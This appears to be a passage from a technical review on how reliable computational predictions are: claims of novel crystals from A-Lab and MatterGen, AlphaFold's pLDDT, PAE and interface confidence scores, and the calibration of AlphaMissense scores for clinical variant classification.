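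The A-Lab team responds that computed databases list every compound as ordered because the calculations can't place a fraction of an atom on a site. The team therefore took an ordered entry to represent the real material even if its elements are partly mixed, and counted either form as a success. Leeman and colleagues reject this because disorder changes magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties. Their objection matters to anyone who picks a crystal for a property computed from its ordered structure.

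In an *Author Correction* published in January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that by "novel" they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, which they had mistakenly left in the training data, and reanalysed the other 40 reported successes by hand. They confirmed 36 and found the X-ray evidence inconclusive for four. These are not the same 36 samples as in the table, which include Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈. Referees reviewed the new analysis. The A-Lab's success rate is now 36 out of 57, or 63%, but the one-line summary in PubMed Central's copy of the paper still has 41 novel compounds from 58 targets.

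The team confirmed a target if models gave a satisfactory fit only when they included it. This test addresses much of the complaint about poor fits, but it doesn't establish the original claim. The 36 successes show that a robot can often make a material with the composition and general structure of a database entry, but not that the predicted order exists or that the material is new.

### MatterGen and TaCr₂O₆

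MatterGen generates crystal structures with requested properties, such as a chosen resistance to compression. To test it, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025), in *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, generated 32,768 structures. They successively narrowed these to 7,919 that contained oxygen, then 2,196 with a low predicted energy, 551 that appeared to be new, 119 whose atoms would vibrate stably, and 75 that were within 30 meV per atom of the hull according to DFT. Experts chose four of these 75 to make.

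Three attempts failed. The manganese-nickel oxide turned out to be mostly a known compound with a different formula. Another target, Cr₂MoO₆, had passed the novelty check because the ICSD didn't list it, although chemists had already made it at high pressure.

The fourth target was TaCr₂O₆. MatterGen's structure has tantalum and chromium on separate sites in a regular sequence, so its repeating unit is three times as long as that of rutile, a common oxide structure. Zeni and colleagues reported that the product was disordered, with tantalum and chromium sharing the sites of ordinary rutile. Their refinement gave a χ² of 3.596 and put the sample at about 98% disordered TaCr₂O₆ and 2% chromium oxide. The sample's resistance to compression was 169 gigapascals, compared with the 200 they had specified.

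Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, refitted the published pattern with a disordered rutile, TaCrO₄, which has equal amounts of tantalum and chromium. Chemists first reported this compound in 1971 and its structure in 1972. The compound's ICSD entry was in the reference data that Zeni and colleagues used to check for novelty. The two disordered structures look different only because they are described in different orientations. After a 90-degree rotation, their atoms coincide to within measurement error.

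Juelsholt's fit has a χ² of 1.508 and gives the composition Ta₀.₄₃Cr₀.₅₇O₂, with 10% chromium oxide in the sample. He traces the discrepancy to the original model, which set the atoms' vibrations to zero. Atoms always vibrate, which weakens some peaks more than others. If a model omits this, the refinement compensates by changing other quantities, such as the amount of each metal on a site.

Zeni and colleagues had tested eight alternatives, including two forms of TaCrO₄ with a different structure, but not disordered TaCrO₄ with the rutile structure.

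The refit is persuasive about the type of structure and less so about the exact composition. Juelsholt's fit had more adjustable quantities, which alone lowers χ² somewhat. To get realistic atomic vibrations, he also had to assume a correction for a diffractometer whose details he didn't know. He accepts that his composition may be wrong too and suggests measuring the sample again. The starting powders contained two chromium atoms for every tantalum atom. That doesn't settle the composition, because it lies between the ratios the two fits imply for the whole sample, about 2.1 for the original and about 1.8 for Juelsholt's.

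Whether TaCr₂O₆ is new depends on whether materials with different proportions of the same elements count as distinct. Zeni and colleagues treat them as distinct, although they call this an open question, and nobody had reported this exact composition before. Juelsholt regards it as another member of a known series of tantalum-chromium oxides. He would consider a new member an important discovery only if it had unusually good properties, and the known compound TaCrO₄ is harder to compress than TaCr₂O₆. He did not contact Zeni and colleagues before publishing. He found no other known compounds among MatterGen's published predictions, except some iron-based oxides that Zeni and colleagues had already identified as probably disordered.

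Experimental chemists often have a stricter definition of discovery than the makers of prediction systems do. Antypov, Vasylenko and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery of Crystalline Inorganic Solids in the Digital Age*, call computed crystals candidates for the laboratory, not discoveries. They also distinguish new compositions from new structures. Under that distinction, TaCr₂O₆ might count as a new composition, but not as a new structure.

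### Finding duplicates automatically

Groups that release predicted crystals in bulk compare each one with known structures, usually with the structure matcher in pymatgen, a widely used software library. The matcher first compares the formulas and treats crystals with different compositions as different. If the formulas agree, it tries to lay one structure over the other and reports whether the atoms coincide within set tolerances.

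A program that compares two crystals can give the wrong answer because the same crystal can be divided into repeating units, or unit cells, in infinitely many ways. Programs try to find a standard cell, but tiny changes in the structure can change which cell they choose. For example, a row of identical atoms 1 ångström apart needs only one atom per cell. If every second atom moves by 0.01 ångströms, the row has hardly changed, but the smallest exact cell now has two atoms and is twice as long. A similar problem arises when a disordered crystal is compared with an ordered version of it, which has a larger cell and different elements on sites that are equivalent in the disordered crystal.

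Zeni and colleagues wrote a matcher to deal with disorder. It finds elements similar enough in atomic size and electronegativity (how strongly atoms attract electrons) that they could replace each other, substitutes a random mixture of them, and compares the structures again. This reduced the share of MatterGen's output that counted as new from 68% to 61%. The effect was much larger for a set of proposed magnets, where the number of stable, distinct and new candidates fell from 107 to 49. Many of these contained iron and manganese, which readily occupy the same sites in a crystal.

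The matcher made no mistakes in a test on 24,256 ordered versions of 1,196 disordered alloys, but only 32 of the alloys shared a formula with another alloy in the test, so it had few chances to make a false match. The matcher compares a prediction with a disordered ICSD entry only if the proportion of each element agrees to within 10%. Chromium makes up 22% of the atoms in TaCr₂O₆ and 17% in TaCrO₄, a relative difference of 25%. Juelsholt attributes the missed match to the choice of unit cell, but the composition rule alone may explain it.

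Daniel Widdowson and Vitaliy Kurlin, at the University of Liverpool, avoid unit cells by comparing distances between atoms. For each atom in a crystal, their method lists the distances to a chosen number of nearest neighbours. *Inorganic synthesis-structure maps in zeolites with machine learning and crystallographic distances* (2023) defines two versions. The Pointwise Distance Distribution keeps a separate list for each kind of atomic environment, while the Average Minimum Distance averages them into a single list. Both are invariants, meaning they stay the same whichever unit cell one uses to describe the crystal.

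In the row of atoms, the first four distances are 1, 1, 2 and 2 ångströms. After every second atom has moved by 0.01, they are 0.99, 1.01, 2 and 2, so a small movement now produces a small difference. *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight* (2026) uses a related invariant with a proven limit. If no atom moves by more than ε, the distance between the old and new crystals is at most 2ε. If two crystals are a distance d apart, at least one atom must therefore move by d/2 or more to make them identical. A desktop computer calculated the invariant for 170,513 ordered ICSD structures in about 35 minutes.

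These methods give a number instead of a yes-or-no answer, so a user still has to choose how close two crystals must be to count as duplicates. *Continuous SUN (Stable, Unique, and Novel) Metric for Generative Modeling* (2025) avoids a cutoff by giving each generated crystal a degree of novelty. The results also depend on whether the comparison includes the elements. Distances between atoms alone would place an ordered crystal close to its disordered parent, as a duplicate search requires, but would also place it close to unrelated compounds with the same structure and similar spacing.

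*SWORD* (2026) accounts for disorder directly. It labels each crystal by its symmetry and by which elements or mixtures occupy each set of equivalent sites. Of the ICSD entries it processed, 46.2% are duplicates by these labels. Most of them need not be errors, since the ICSD often has several measurements of one compound.

However, a program can find only what its reference data contain. Di Gianluca and colleagues screened out known compounds mainly by using database labels, but a later literature search found earlier reports of three of the compounds they had made.

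### Predicting disorder before the experiment

The classifier by Jakob and colleagues predicts disorder from a compound's formula alone, so chemists can use it before attempting a synthesis. It represents each element as a list of numbers summarising its chemistry and feeds these lists into a neural network. The network was right for 90% of test cases, compared with 75% for a simpler rule based only on the pair of elements most likely to share a site. Elements that share a site are nearly always similar, but many similar elements don't share one, so the other elements in the compound matter too. With a cutoff of 70% probability, the classifier wrongly flags just under 5% of ordered compounds as disordered. It doesn't identify which elements will share a site.

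In an independent test, Di Gianluca and colleagues at the University of Florida tried to make 34 predicted three-element compounds from the Materials Project and two other large databases. They used arc melting, in which an electric arc melts the elements together. Six of the 34 formed the predicted low-energy structure, and two formed a different ordered structure with the same composition. Ten gave a disordered version, one gave another kind of random mixture, 11 separated into several compounds, and the team couldn't identify the products of the last four. Only three were both ordered as predicted and entirely new to the literature: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si.

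The classifier had given 14 of the targets a disorder probability above 50%. None of these was shown to form the predicted structure, and nine formed the disordered version. For three of the nine, the ordered structure fits the pattern equally well, so the results may be slightly less clear-cut than they look. Fast cooling can also trap disorder that would vanish in a slowly cooled sample, but when the team heated two of the disordered products at 1,000°C for a week, the predicted order still didn't appear.

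Success rates in other trials range widely. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds in a single well-understood chemical family, and another that made none of 15 sulfides and selenides. A success rate from one of these trials is therefore a poor guide to whether a compound listed in a database can be made if it belongs to a different chemical family. Di Gianluca and colleagues also note that earlier papers had reported six of the seven compounds made by Prein and colleagues.

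Combining three computed filters predicted which targets would form an ordered structure better than the hull alone. Eleven of the Florida targets had a disorder probability below 20%, lay below the hull in the Open Quantum Materials Database and had stable atomic vibrations. Eight of these (73%) formed an ordered structure, and none of the other 23 did. The team seems to have chosen this combination after seeing the results, so the success rate for new targets will probably be lower. The disorder classifier was also trained on compounds that chemists had already made, and may do worse on combinations of elements that nobody has tried.

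## Proteins: confidence scores attached to every prediction

Unlike the crystal releases, AlphaFold's predictions have come with confidence scores since 2021. It scores the local accuracy of every amino acid in a model and estimates, for every pair, how far one may be misplaced relative to the other. In September 2026, EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* reported over 260 million predictions. For nearly all of them, these scores are the only evidence of accuracy a user has.

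### Local accuracy: lDDT and pLDDT

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues. Each residue has a backbone section, centred on a carbon atom called the Cα, and a side chain that differs between the 20 kinds of amino acid.

The local distance difference test (lDDT) compares a predicted structure with an experimental one without laying one on top of the other. As *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* explains, a program first finds all pairs of atoms that lie within a set distance of each other in the experimental structure, usually 15 ångströms. It then works out what share of those distances the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, and averages the four shares. Suppose a prediction reproduces 70% of the distances around a residue to within 0.5 ångströms, 92% to within 1, 98% to within 2 and all of them to within 4. The residue's lDDT is then

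(70 + 92 + 98 + 100) / 4 = 90.

A score of 90 is therefore compatible with errors of more than 0.5 ångströms in 30% of the distances.

Calculating lDDT requires an experimental structure, so AlphaFold's developers trained the system to predict it. AlphaFold 2 represents each residue by a list of 384 numbers, and a small network turns this list into an estimate of the residue's lDDT. The proteins used in training had known structures, so the program could calculate the true lDDT and adjust the network to bring its estimates closer. For a new protein, the network's estimate is the predicted lDDT, or pLDDT. AlphaFold 2 predicts the version of lDDT that uses Cα atoms alone, so its pLDDT depends on the side chains only indirectly.

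Users usually divide the scale at 90, 70 and 50. *Protocol for deriving distance restraints from AlphaFold* gives the common interpretation. Above 90, both the backbone and the side chains should be accurate. Between 70 and 90, the backbone is generally right but the side chains are less reliable. Between 50 and 70, the prediction may be wrong, and below 50 the region is probably disordered. (Unlike disorder in a crystal, this means that part of the chain has no fixed shape.)

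### Relative position: predicted aligned error

Many proteins consist of compact units called domains, joined by flexible links. AlphaFold can predict each domain accurately and still put the domains in the wrong positions relative to each other. If a domain turns by 20 degrees around a hinge, a residue 40 ångströms from the hinge moves by about 14 ångströms. The distances inside the domain stay the same, and most of a residue's near neighbours belong to its own domain, so its lDDT hardly changes.

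Predicted aligned error (PAE) covers this kind of mistake. Dunbrack (2025), in *Rēs ipSAE loquunt*, sets out the definition. Take two residues, i and j. Place the predicted structure over the experimental one so that the backbone atoms of residue i coincide. The aligned error is the distance between the predicted and experimental positions of residue j's Cα. AlphaFold has no experimental structure for a new protein, so it divides the range from 0 to 32 ångströms into 64 equal bins and estimates the probability that the error falls into each. The PAE is the average over the bins:

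PAE(i, j) = Σ p_b × Δ_b,

where p_b is the probability of bin b and Δ_b is the distance at its centre. The result for i and j can differ from the result for j and i, because the alignment is different.

The PAE values for a protein form a square grid, in which low values within each domain but high values between domains mean that the domains' shapes are probably right but their arrangement is uncertain. In *AlphaFold Database expands to proteome-scale quaternary structures*, Han, Tsenkov and colleagues describe a fungal enzyme with an average pLDDT of 94.7 but PAE values that show uncertainty about how its domains fit together. This uncertainty fell when the researchers modelled two copies of the enzyme bound to each other.

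Repeated predictions can reveal the same problem. *Bromodomain dimers* reports four AlphaFold 3 runs on a pair of copies of BRD4, a long human protein with two domains called bromodomains. In three runs, the two bromodomains within each copy touched each other. In the fourth, the second bromodomain of one copy touched the second bromodomain of the other. High PAE values correctly indicated that these arrangements were unreliable.

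### How the scores compare with experiments

DeepMind published the original evidence for pLDDT in 2021. Across proteins with known structures, pLDDT had a correlation of 0.76 with true lDDT and was as likely to be too low as too high. That correlation means pLDDT accounts for about 58% of the variation in accuracy, so it is informative on average but can be far from the true value for a single residue.

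Comparing AlphaFold's predictions with the Protein Data Bank is an imperfect test, because some of the experimental structures there fit their data badly. Where the two disagree, AlphaFold could be right. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, tested this by going back to the X-ray data. X-ray crystallography produces a map of electron density in the crystal, and a correct model should put its atoms where the density is high. The team calculated maps for 102 recent structures without using the published models. They started from AlphaFold predictions, so any bias in the maps should favour AlphaFold.

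AlphaFold's predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the maps, compared with 0.86 for the published models. Some of the difference came from gradual distortion and misplaced domains. When Terwilliger and colleagues smoothly warped the predictions towards the published models, the correlation rose to 0.67. The remaining gap came from more local errors. In one structure, AlphaFold gave six consecutive residues pLDDT scores above 90, but the backbone it predicted for them clearly did not match the density.

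To find out how much of the disagreement came from ordinary flexibility, the researchers also compared 926 pairs of experimental structures, each pair showing the same protein crystallised in two different arrangements. The table gives the errors in Cα positions.

| Residues | Median difference (ångströms) | Share differing by more than 2 ångströms |
|---|---:|---:|
| pLDDT above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
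| pLDDT 80–90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| pLDDT 70–80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| pLDDT below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |
| Same protein in two crystals | 0.3 | 5% |

The scores clearly rank residues by accuracy, but one in ten of the best-scoring residues is still more than 2 ångströms out of place. The team measured these errors after aligning whole chains, so they include the effect of misplaced domains, which pLDDT doesn't cover. The errors therefore don't prove that pLDDT is badly calibrated, but they still matter to a user who needs to know where an atom is.

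The lower rows are less certain because only about 2% of the residues in the sample fell in each of the two lowest groups, while 86% scored above 90. Across all human proteins, only 36% of residues score above 90 and 42% score below 70, so a user who accepts only the top group discards almost two-thirds of the human residues in the database.

Side chains matter most to drug designers, since drugs usually bind to them. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% of predicted side chains differed substantially from the published structure, and 7% of the total were clearly incompatible with the density map. The corresponding figures for pairs of crystals were 6% and 2%. The team also checked 733 residues that the original publications discussed by name, often because of their function. Again 7% were incompatible with the map, so AlphaFold was no more accurate at these sites than elsewhere.

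Whether such errors matter depends on the use. Terwilliger and colleagues note that an error of about 1 ångström matters little for comparing distantly related proteins, which often differ by 2 or 3 ångströms anyway. The same error can spoil efforts to work out how a small molecule fits into a binding site.

### Implausible structures with high scores

The density maps cover proteins that crystallise, which usually have a compact, stable shape. Sarti and Cazals (2026), in *Fold or flop*, looked for errors across the whole set of predicted structures for human proteins, most of which have no experimental counterpart. For each residue, they counted the Cα atoms within 10 ångströms of its own Cα, and used these counts to describe how tightly each part of a model is packed. They then trained a program to distinguish well-packed or genuinely disordered regions from implausible ones, such as very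 long helices with sharp bends.

Of 23,393 human predictions, 3,711 (15.8%) had a pLDDT confidence score of at least 70 but poor packing scores for at least a tenth of their residues. Of these, 480 (2.1% of the total) had poor packing scores for at least half their residues. Long, bent helices were the most common problem. Three standard programs for checking protein structures did not pick out these predictions, because the angles between neighbouring atoms were normal or the programs gave low scores to all loosely packed structures, including truly disordered ones.

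The 15.8% is the rate at which two scores disagree, not an error rate. Sarti and Cazals acknowledge that some of their training labels are wrong, and they took some of their implausible examples from the predicted human protein structures they later scored. Some long helices may also be real, because they can wrap around a partner missing from the model.

There is better evidence that AlphaFold sometimes predicts structure in regions that are disordered. One study examined 273 proteins with laboratory evidence of disorder but no experimental structure. In some groups of similarly packed models, AlphaFold assigned helices or other regular structure to as many as 80% of the residues known to be disordered. Using low pLDDT to find disordered regions would miss those with high scores.

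### What a high score leaves open

A protein in a cell may switch between several shapes, but an entry in the AlphaFold Database shows only one. A high pLDDT means that this shape probably resembles an experimental structure, but not that it is the only shape or the one that matters for a particular function. pLDDT also does not measure how flexible a compact protein is. Terwilliger and colleagues describe a prediction that did not fit the density map at two residues where the map was discontinuous, which suggested that the chain took several positions there. AlphaFold may have predicted one of the less common positions.

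The single-chain entries also leave out everything else in the cell. AlphaFold 2 doesn't model small molecules, metal ions or chemical modifications, although any of these can change a protein's shape. AlphaFold 3 can predict a protein and a small molecule together, but the molecule's placement needs a separate confidence score. *Rēs ipSAE adhūc loquuntur* (Dunbrack, 2026) proposes a score based on PAE, which Dunbrack tested on 82 complexes that he hadn't used to develop it. With a cutoff of 0.5, the score separated AlphaFold 3's right placements from its wrong ones with a balanced accuracy of 94% (the average of its success rates on the two groups). However, he counted a placement as right if it was within 5 ångströms of the experimental one, which is too loose for detailed drug design.

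A missing partner can also make a score too low. Han and colleagues modelled a protein from the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* as a single chain and got an average pLDDT of 51. Modelling two copies together raised the average to 86, because each chain supplied part of the other's fold. For a protein from the parasite *Trypanosoma brucei*, a better selection of related sequences raised the score from 68 to 80. A low score can therefore mean that AlphaFold lacked information rather than that the protein is disordered.

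pLDDT estimates how accurate the predicted coordinates are, not how stable the protein is, so it doesn't show what a mutation does. A mutation may make a protein unfold easily in the cell while AlphaFold still predicts the normal fold with a high score. Conversely, Sarti and Cazals cite work in which changing only five residues led AlphaFold to predict a drastically different structure, often with similar confidence, even though the changes should have had little biological effect.

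### Scores for complexes: ipTM and ipSAE

Many proteins function only when bound to others. Two bound chains form a homodimer if they are identical and a heterodimer if they differ. AlphaFold will produce a structure for any two chains, including chains that never meet in nature, so users have to infer from the scores whether the proteins bind. *Computational prediction resolves thousands of homooligomeric phage protein structures* modelled 196 known homodimers and 168 monomers (proteins that stay single) from viruses that infect bacteria, each as a pair of chains. pLDDT separated the two groups only modestly, while scores for the interface, the surface where the chains meet, did much better.

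The most common interface score is ipTM, the interface predicted TM-score. It derives from the TM-score, an older measure of how closely a model matches an experimental structure:

TM = (1/L) Σ 1 / (1 + (d/d₀)²),

where L is the number of residues, d is each residue's distance from its correct position, and d₀ is a scale that grows with the length of the protein:

d₀ = 1.24 × ∛(L − 15) − 1.8.

A residue in exactly the right place contributes 1 to the sum, and one that is d₀ away from it contributes 0.5. d₀ is about 8 ångströms for a protein of 500 residues. To calculate ipTM, AlphaFold uses its predicted aligned errors in place of d. It aligns on one residue in chain A, averages the contributions of all the residues in chain B, repeats this for every residue in both chains, and keeps the highest average.

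The weakness of ipTM is that it averages over the whole of the other chain. Dunbrack illustrates this with KRAS, a signalling protein often mutated in cancer, and the part of another protein, RAF1, that binds to it. With only the ordered parts, AlphaFold gives an ipTM of 0.9. When he added 120 disordered residues to each chain, the predicted contact remained the same but ipTM fell to 0.59. The disordered residues now made up 41% of KRAS and contributed about 0.2 each, whereas the rest contributed about 0.9:

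0.59 × 0.9 + 0.41 × 0.2 ≈ 0.61.

Dunbrack's alternative, ipSAE (interaction prediction score from aligned errors), averages only over residues whose PAE relative to the aligned residue is below a cutoff, typically 10 or 15 ångströms. It gives the lengthened KRAS complex a score of 0.8. Excluding residues with high PAE could also give a false complex a high score, so ipSAE recalculates d₀ from the number of residues that remain. In Dunbrack's test on RAF1 and RIPK1, which are not known to bind, the cutoff alone gave a score of 0.46. Only 75 residues passed the cutoff, so recalculating d₀ reduced it from 11.75 to 3.05 ångströms and lowered the score to 0.04. With the smaller d₀, a residue with a PAE of 10 ångströms contributes 0.09 instead of 0.58.

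Aligning on chain A and scoring chain B gives a different ipSAE from aligning on B and scoring A. Dunbrack reports the larger of the two values, but Han and colleagues use the smaller. A cutoff chosen for one version doesn't apply to the other.

### The 2026 release of complexes

Han and colleagues predicted 23,441,822 homodimers, one for each protein of suitable length in 4,777 species or strains. They also predicted 7,620,644 heterodimers, using pairs listed as physically interacting in STRING, a database that combines many kinds of evidence. They set no minimum strength of evidence for these pairs.

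The test set for choosing a cutoff contained 1,968 known homodimers and 2,211 monomers, all with experimental structures that appeared after September 2021, when AlphaFold-Multimer's training data ended. Of the four interface scores compared, ipSAE separated the two groups best. At a cutoff of 0.6, precision was 0.859 and recall was 0.655, so about one in seven proteins accepted as homodimers was actually a monomer, and about a third of the real homodimers were missed.

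To be released, a prediction also needed an average pLDDT of at least 70 and no more than ten pairs of backbone atoms impossibly close together. In all, 1,754,242 homodimers passed, or about 7.5%. The database gives each of them one of three labels.

| Label | ipSAE | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Very high confidence | 0.8 or more | 972,625 | 55% |
| Confident | 0.7 to 0.8 | 438,879 | 25% |
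| Low confidence | 0.6 to 0.7 | 342,738 | 20% |

A fifth of the predictions EMBL announced as "high-confidence" therefore have a low-confidence label on the website. Han and colleagues report the precision for all predictions scoring above 0.6, not for each label, so a user can't convert a label into a probability.

They also checked the predictions for consistency. Within groups of nearly identical sequences, 95.9% of the complexes closely matched the group's representative. Small differences in sequence therefore rarely change the prediction much, but this check would miss an error repeated across a group.

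### What the test figures imply for the whole release

The study's precision depends on the mix of proteins in its test set, where 47% were dimers. Han and colleagues don't adjust it for other mixes, but their figures are enough for a rough calculation. A recall of 0.655 means that 1,289 of the 1,968 dimers passed. For precision to be 0.859, about 212 monomers must have passed as well, which is 9.6% of the 2,211. Now suppose that only one protein in five truly forms a homodimer. Out of 1,000 proteins, the cutoff would accept 131 of the 200 dimers and 77 of the 800 monomers:

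precision = 131 / (131 + 77) ≈ 0.63.

More than a third of the accepted predictions would then be false. One in five is a plausible base rate for some species. *Reliable identification of homodimers using AlphaFold* (Narrowe and Elofsson, 2026) cites estimates that 20% of the proteins in two eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi) and 45% of those in bacteria and archaea bind to copies of themselves. At 45%, the same calculation gives a precision of 0.85. These base rates are uncertain because they come from an earlier set of AlphaFold predictions.

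The 7.5% pass rate shows that the test set doesn't represent the whole release. If monomers passed at the 9.6% rate seen in the test, at least 9.6% of the release should have met the ipSAE cutoff, even if it contained no dimers. The extra conditions explain part of the shortfall, since the pLDDT requirement alone removed about 15% of the data. But the release probably also contains many proteins that rarely get a high ipSAE, such as long proteins with large disordered regions, which are uncommon among experimental structures. So neither 0.859 nor 0.63 is a measured precision for the release, and the true figure could be higher or lower than both.

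Narrowe and Elofsson's test suggests that homodimers are especially hard to identify. They assembled 716 homodimers and 1,367 proteins that don't appear to bind to themselves, and removed close relatives so that no family would dominate. When they set the cutoff so that only 1% of the negatives passed, AlphaFold identified 22% of the homodimers. In a similar test on heterodimers, it identified 81%. If one protein in five forms a homodimer, about 85% of the proteins that passed this cutoff would be real homodimers, but a user would miss almost four-fifths of all homodimers.

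They think related proteins skew AlphaFold's scores. Many of the proteins that scored high but don't bind to copies of themselves had relatives that do, and relatives often differ in this respect. Only about 60% of a dimer's relatives formed the same type of complex, even among proteins with closely similar structures. A statistical model that took this into account raised the share of homodimers found from 27% to 36% on held-out proteins, although the sample was too small to rule out chance.

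ipSAE did no better than ipTM in this test, which conflicts with Han and colleagues' comparison. The sequences came from experimental structures, and researchers often trim disordered regions before they try to crystallise a protein, so ipSAE had little to correct. It may still be the better choice for the full-length sequences in the database. The negatives are also uncertain in both studies, because a protein that is single in one experiment may form pairs under other conditions.

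### Heterodimers

The same conditions accepted 56,956 heterodimers, or 0.75% of those predicted. Han and colleagues held them back, calling them only "tentatively high-confidence", because the accepted pairs tended to have chains of similar length and sequence. The cutoff had been chosen for homodimers and seemed to favour heterodimers that resembled them. Pairs with stronger evidence in the STRING database passed more often, which suggests that the scores also reflect real binding.

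Base rates are a much greater problem when searching for new partners among all possible pairs. According to Narrowe and Elofsson, the chance that two randomly chosen proteins bind is about 0.1%. With a recall of 81% and a false-positive rate of 1%, only 7.5% of the pairs predicted to bind in a search through random pairs would actually do so. Starting from STRING, as Han and colleagues did, raises the base rate by an unknown amount.

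Closely related proteins are difficult to tell apart, even with laboratory data for every pairing. Leucine zippers are helical segments through which certain proteins pair up, and small differences in sequence determine which ones do. *Assessing the validity of leucine zipper constructs predicted by AlphaFold* tested AlphaFold against earlier laboratory measurements of 1,928 possible pairings, of which 286 were likely to form and 1,642 were not. It had a high false-positive rate. *Assessing scoring metrics for AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold3 protein complex predictions* (Genz, 2025) examined pairs of chains from large complexes and found that interface scores also have limits when two proteins do bind but can do so in several arrangements.

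The database has since added some heterodimers from a narrower project. Han, Narain and colleagues, in *Systematic exploration of predicted quaternary structures within pandemic-relevant viral proteomes*, report 5,279 high-confidence heterodimers and 2,749 homodimers from viruses that affect human health. Of the 1,598 groups of similar interfaces among them, 471 have no detectable match among experimental structures, so the predictions most interesting to a virologist have the least independent support.

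Better calibration could replace the fixed cutoffs. Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga (2026), in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, convert interface scores into probabilities that a predicted interface is close enough to the experimental one. They use isotonic regression, which fits a curve to known cases, requiring only that a higher score never gives a lower probability. A user could then read a score as, say, a 70% chance of a good interface. These probabilities would hold only for proteins like those in the calibration set, and a set of known complexes contains no proteins that fail to bind.

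## Variant effects: turning a score into clinical evidence

DeepMind built AlphaMissense to assess what a mutation does to a protein, which AlphaFold's confidence scores don't show. AlphaMissense gives every missense variant a score between 0 and 1. A patient's report has to use classes with fixed meanings, so a clinical laboratory can't copy the score into it directly. The laboratory first has to decide how much the score should change its estimate of the chance that the variant causes disease.

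### How laboratories classify variants

Laboratories in many countries follow guidelines that the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) and the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP) published in 2015. The guidelines sort variants into five classes: pathogenic, likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign. An analyst records each piece of evidence under a code and gives it a strength of supporting, moderate, strong or very strong. PM1, for example, means the variant lies in a critical part of the protein, and it normally counts as moderate. Computer predictions have two codes, PP3 if they suggest the variant is harmful and BP4 if they suggest it is harmless.

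Under the combining rules, one very strong criterion and one strong one are enough to classify a variant as pathogenic, as *Exploring TTN variants as genetic insights into cardiomyopathy pathogenesis* explains. Variants with too little evidence or conflicting evidence remain of uncertain significance. *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* (Chen, Fayer and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 90% of the missense variants in ClinVar are in this class, and doctors can't use them to guide treatment.

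The 2015 guidelines limited PP3 and BP4 to supporting strength and required several programs to agree, but they set no cutoffs. *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations* (Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues, 2022) points out that many of the programs overlap, so their agreement may add little. Laboratories also applied the rule differently.

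The guidelines don't assign numbers to words such as "moderate" either. In 2018 Sean Tavtigian and colleagues showed that the rules for combining evidence behave roughly like Bayes' theorem. In their analysis, "likely pathogenic" means a probability of 90% to 99%, and "pathogenic" means at least 99%. Their later points system gives 1 point for supporting evidence, 2 for moderate, 4 for strong and 8 for very strong, with negative points for benign evidence. *A scalable approach to resolving variants of uncertain significance* classifies a variant as pathogenic if its total is 10 or more, likely pathogenic if it is 6 to 9, and uncertain if it is 0 to 5.

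### What AlphaMissense predicts

DeepMind made AlphaMissense by training AlphaFold further on variants from humans and closely related primates. According to Google DeepMind's *A catalogue of genetic mutations to help pinpoint the cause of diseases* (2023), variants common in these populations were labelled benign, and variants that nobody had seen were labelled pathogenic. The pathogenic label is often wrong for an individual variant, because sequencing had found only about 4 million of the 71 million possible missense variants in people, and many of the rest must be harmless. But the unseen variants are still more likely to be harmful than the common ones, because natural selection tends to remove harmful variants.

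AlphaMissense calculates a variant's score from the structure around the altered amino acid and from patterns in related protein sequences. It doesn't predict how the variant changes the protein's structure or stability. The developers label a variant likely pathogenic if it scores above 0.564 and likely benign if it scores below 0.340. *Adaptation of ACMG/AMP Guidelines for Clinical Classification of BMPR2 Variants* gives the same cutoffs. Google DeepMind says the predictions are not designed for direct use in the clinic and that users should interpret them alongside other evidence.

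### From a score to a likelihood ratio

Pejaver and colleagues developed a way to convert any predictor's score into evidence of a stated strength. They worked with ClinGen, a consortium that sets standards for interpreting genes and variants.

The conversion uses the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often a result occurs among pathogenic variants than among benign ones. Bayes' theorem gives

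posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds,

where the prior odds describe the variant before anyone considers the evidence. The base rate of 4.41% that Bergquist and colleagues use is this team's estimate for rare missense variants in disease genes, and it gives prior odds of 0.0441 / 0.9559, or about 0.046.

The team had to estimate the 4.41% rather than count it, because most of these variants have no known class. They started with a large set of variants from gnomAD, a database of variants found by sequencing the general population, and a model that scored how closely each one resembled known pathogenic variants. A program then drew a known pathogenic variant at random, removed its closest match from the gnomAD set, and repeated this. The matches stay close until the set runs out of pathogenic variants, when the distance to the nearest match rises sharply. The share of the set removed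 by that point is the estimate.

In the Bayesian version of the guidelines, each strength of evidence has a likelihood ratio that is the square of the ratio for the next weaker strength. The team chose the highest ratio so that the guidelines' combinations of evidence would generally reach a 90% probability of pathogenicity for "likely pathogenic" and 99% for "pathogenic". The last column of the table shows the formula's result for a variant with no other evidence.

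| Strength | Points | Likelihood ratio | Probability of being pathogenic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Supporting | 1 | 2.41 | 10.0% |
| Moderate | 2 | 5.79 | 21.1% |
| Strong | 4 | 33.5 | 60.7% |
| Very strong | 8 | 1,124 | 98.1% |

Each point multiplies the odds by about 2.41. Six points multiply them by 194, which raises the probability from 4.41% to 90%, the minimum for likely pathogenic.

These values depend heavily on the prior. Tavtigian and colleagues originally assumed 10%, based on clinical experience, which gives ratios of 2.08, 4.33, 18.7 and 350 (Laner 2026, a talk on the guidelines). A result that counts as strong under the 10% prior may therefore fall well short of strong under the 4.41% prior.

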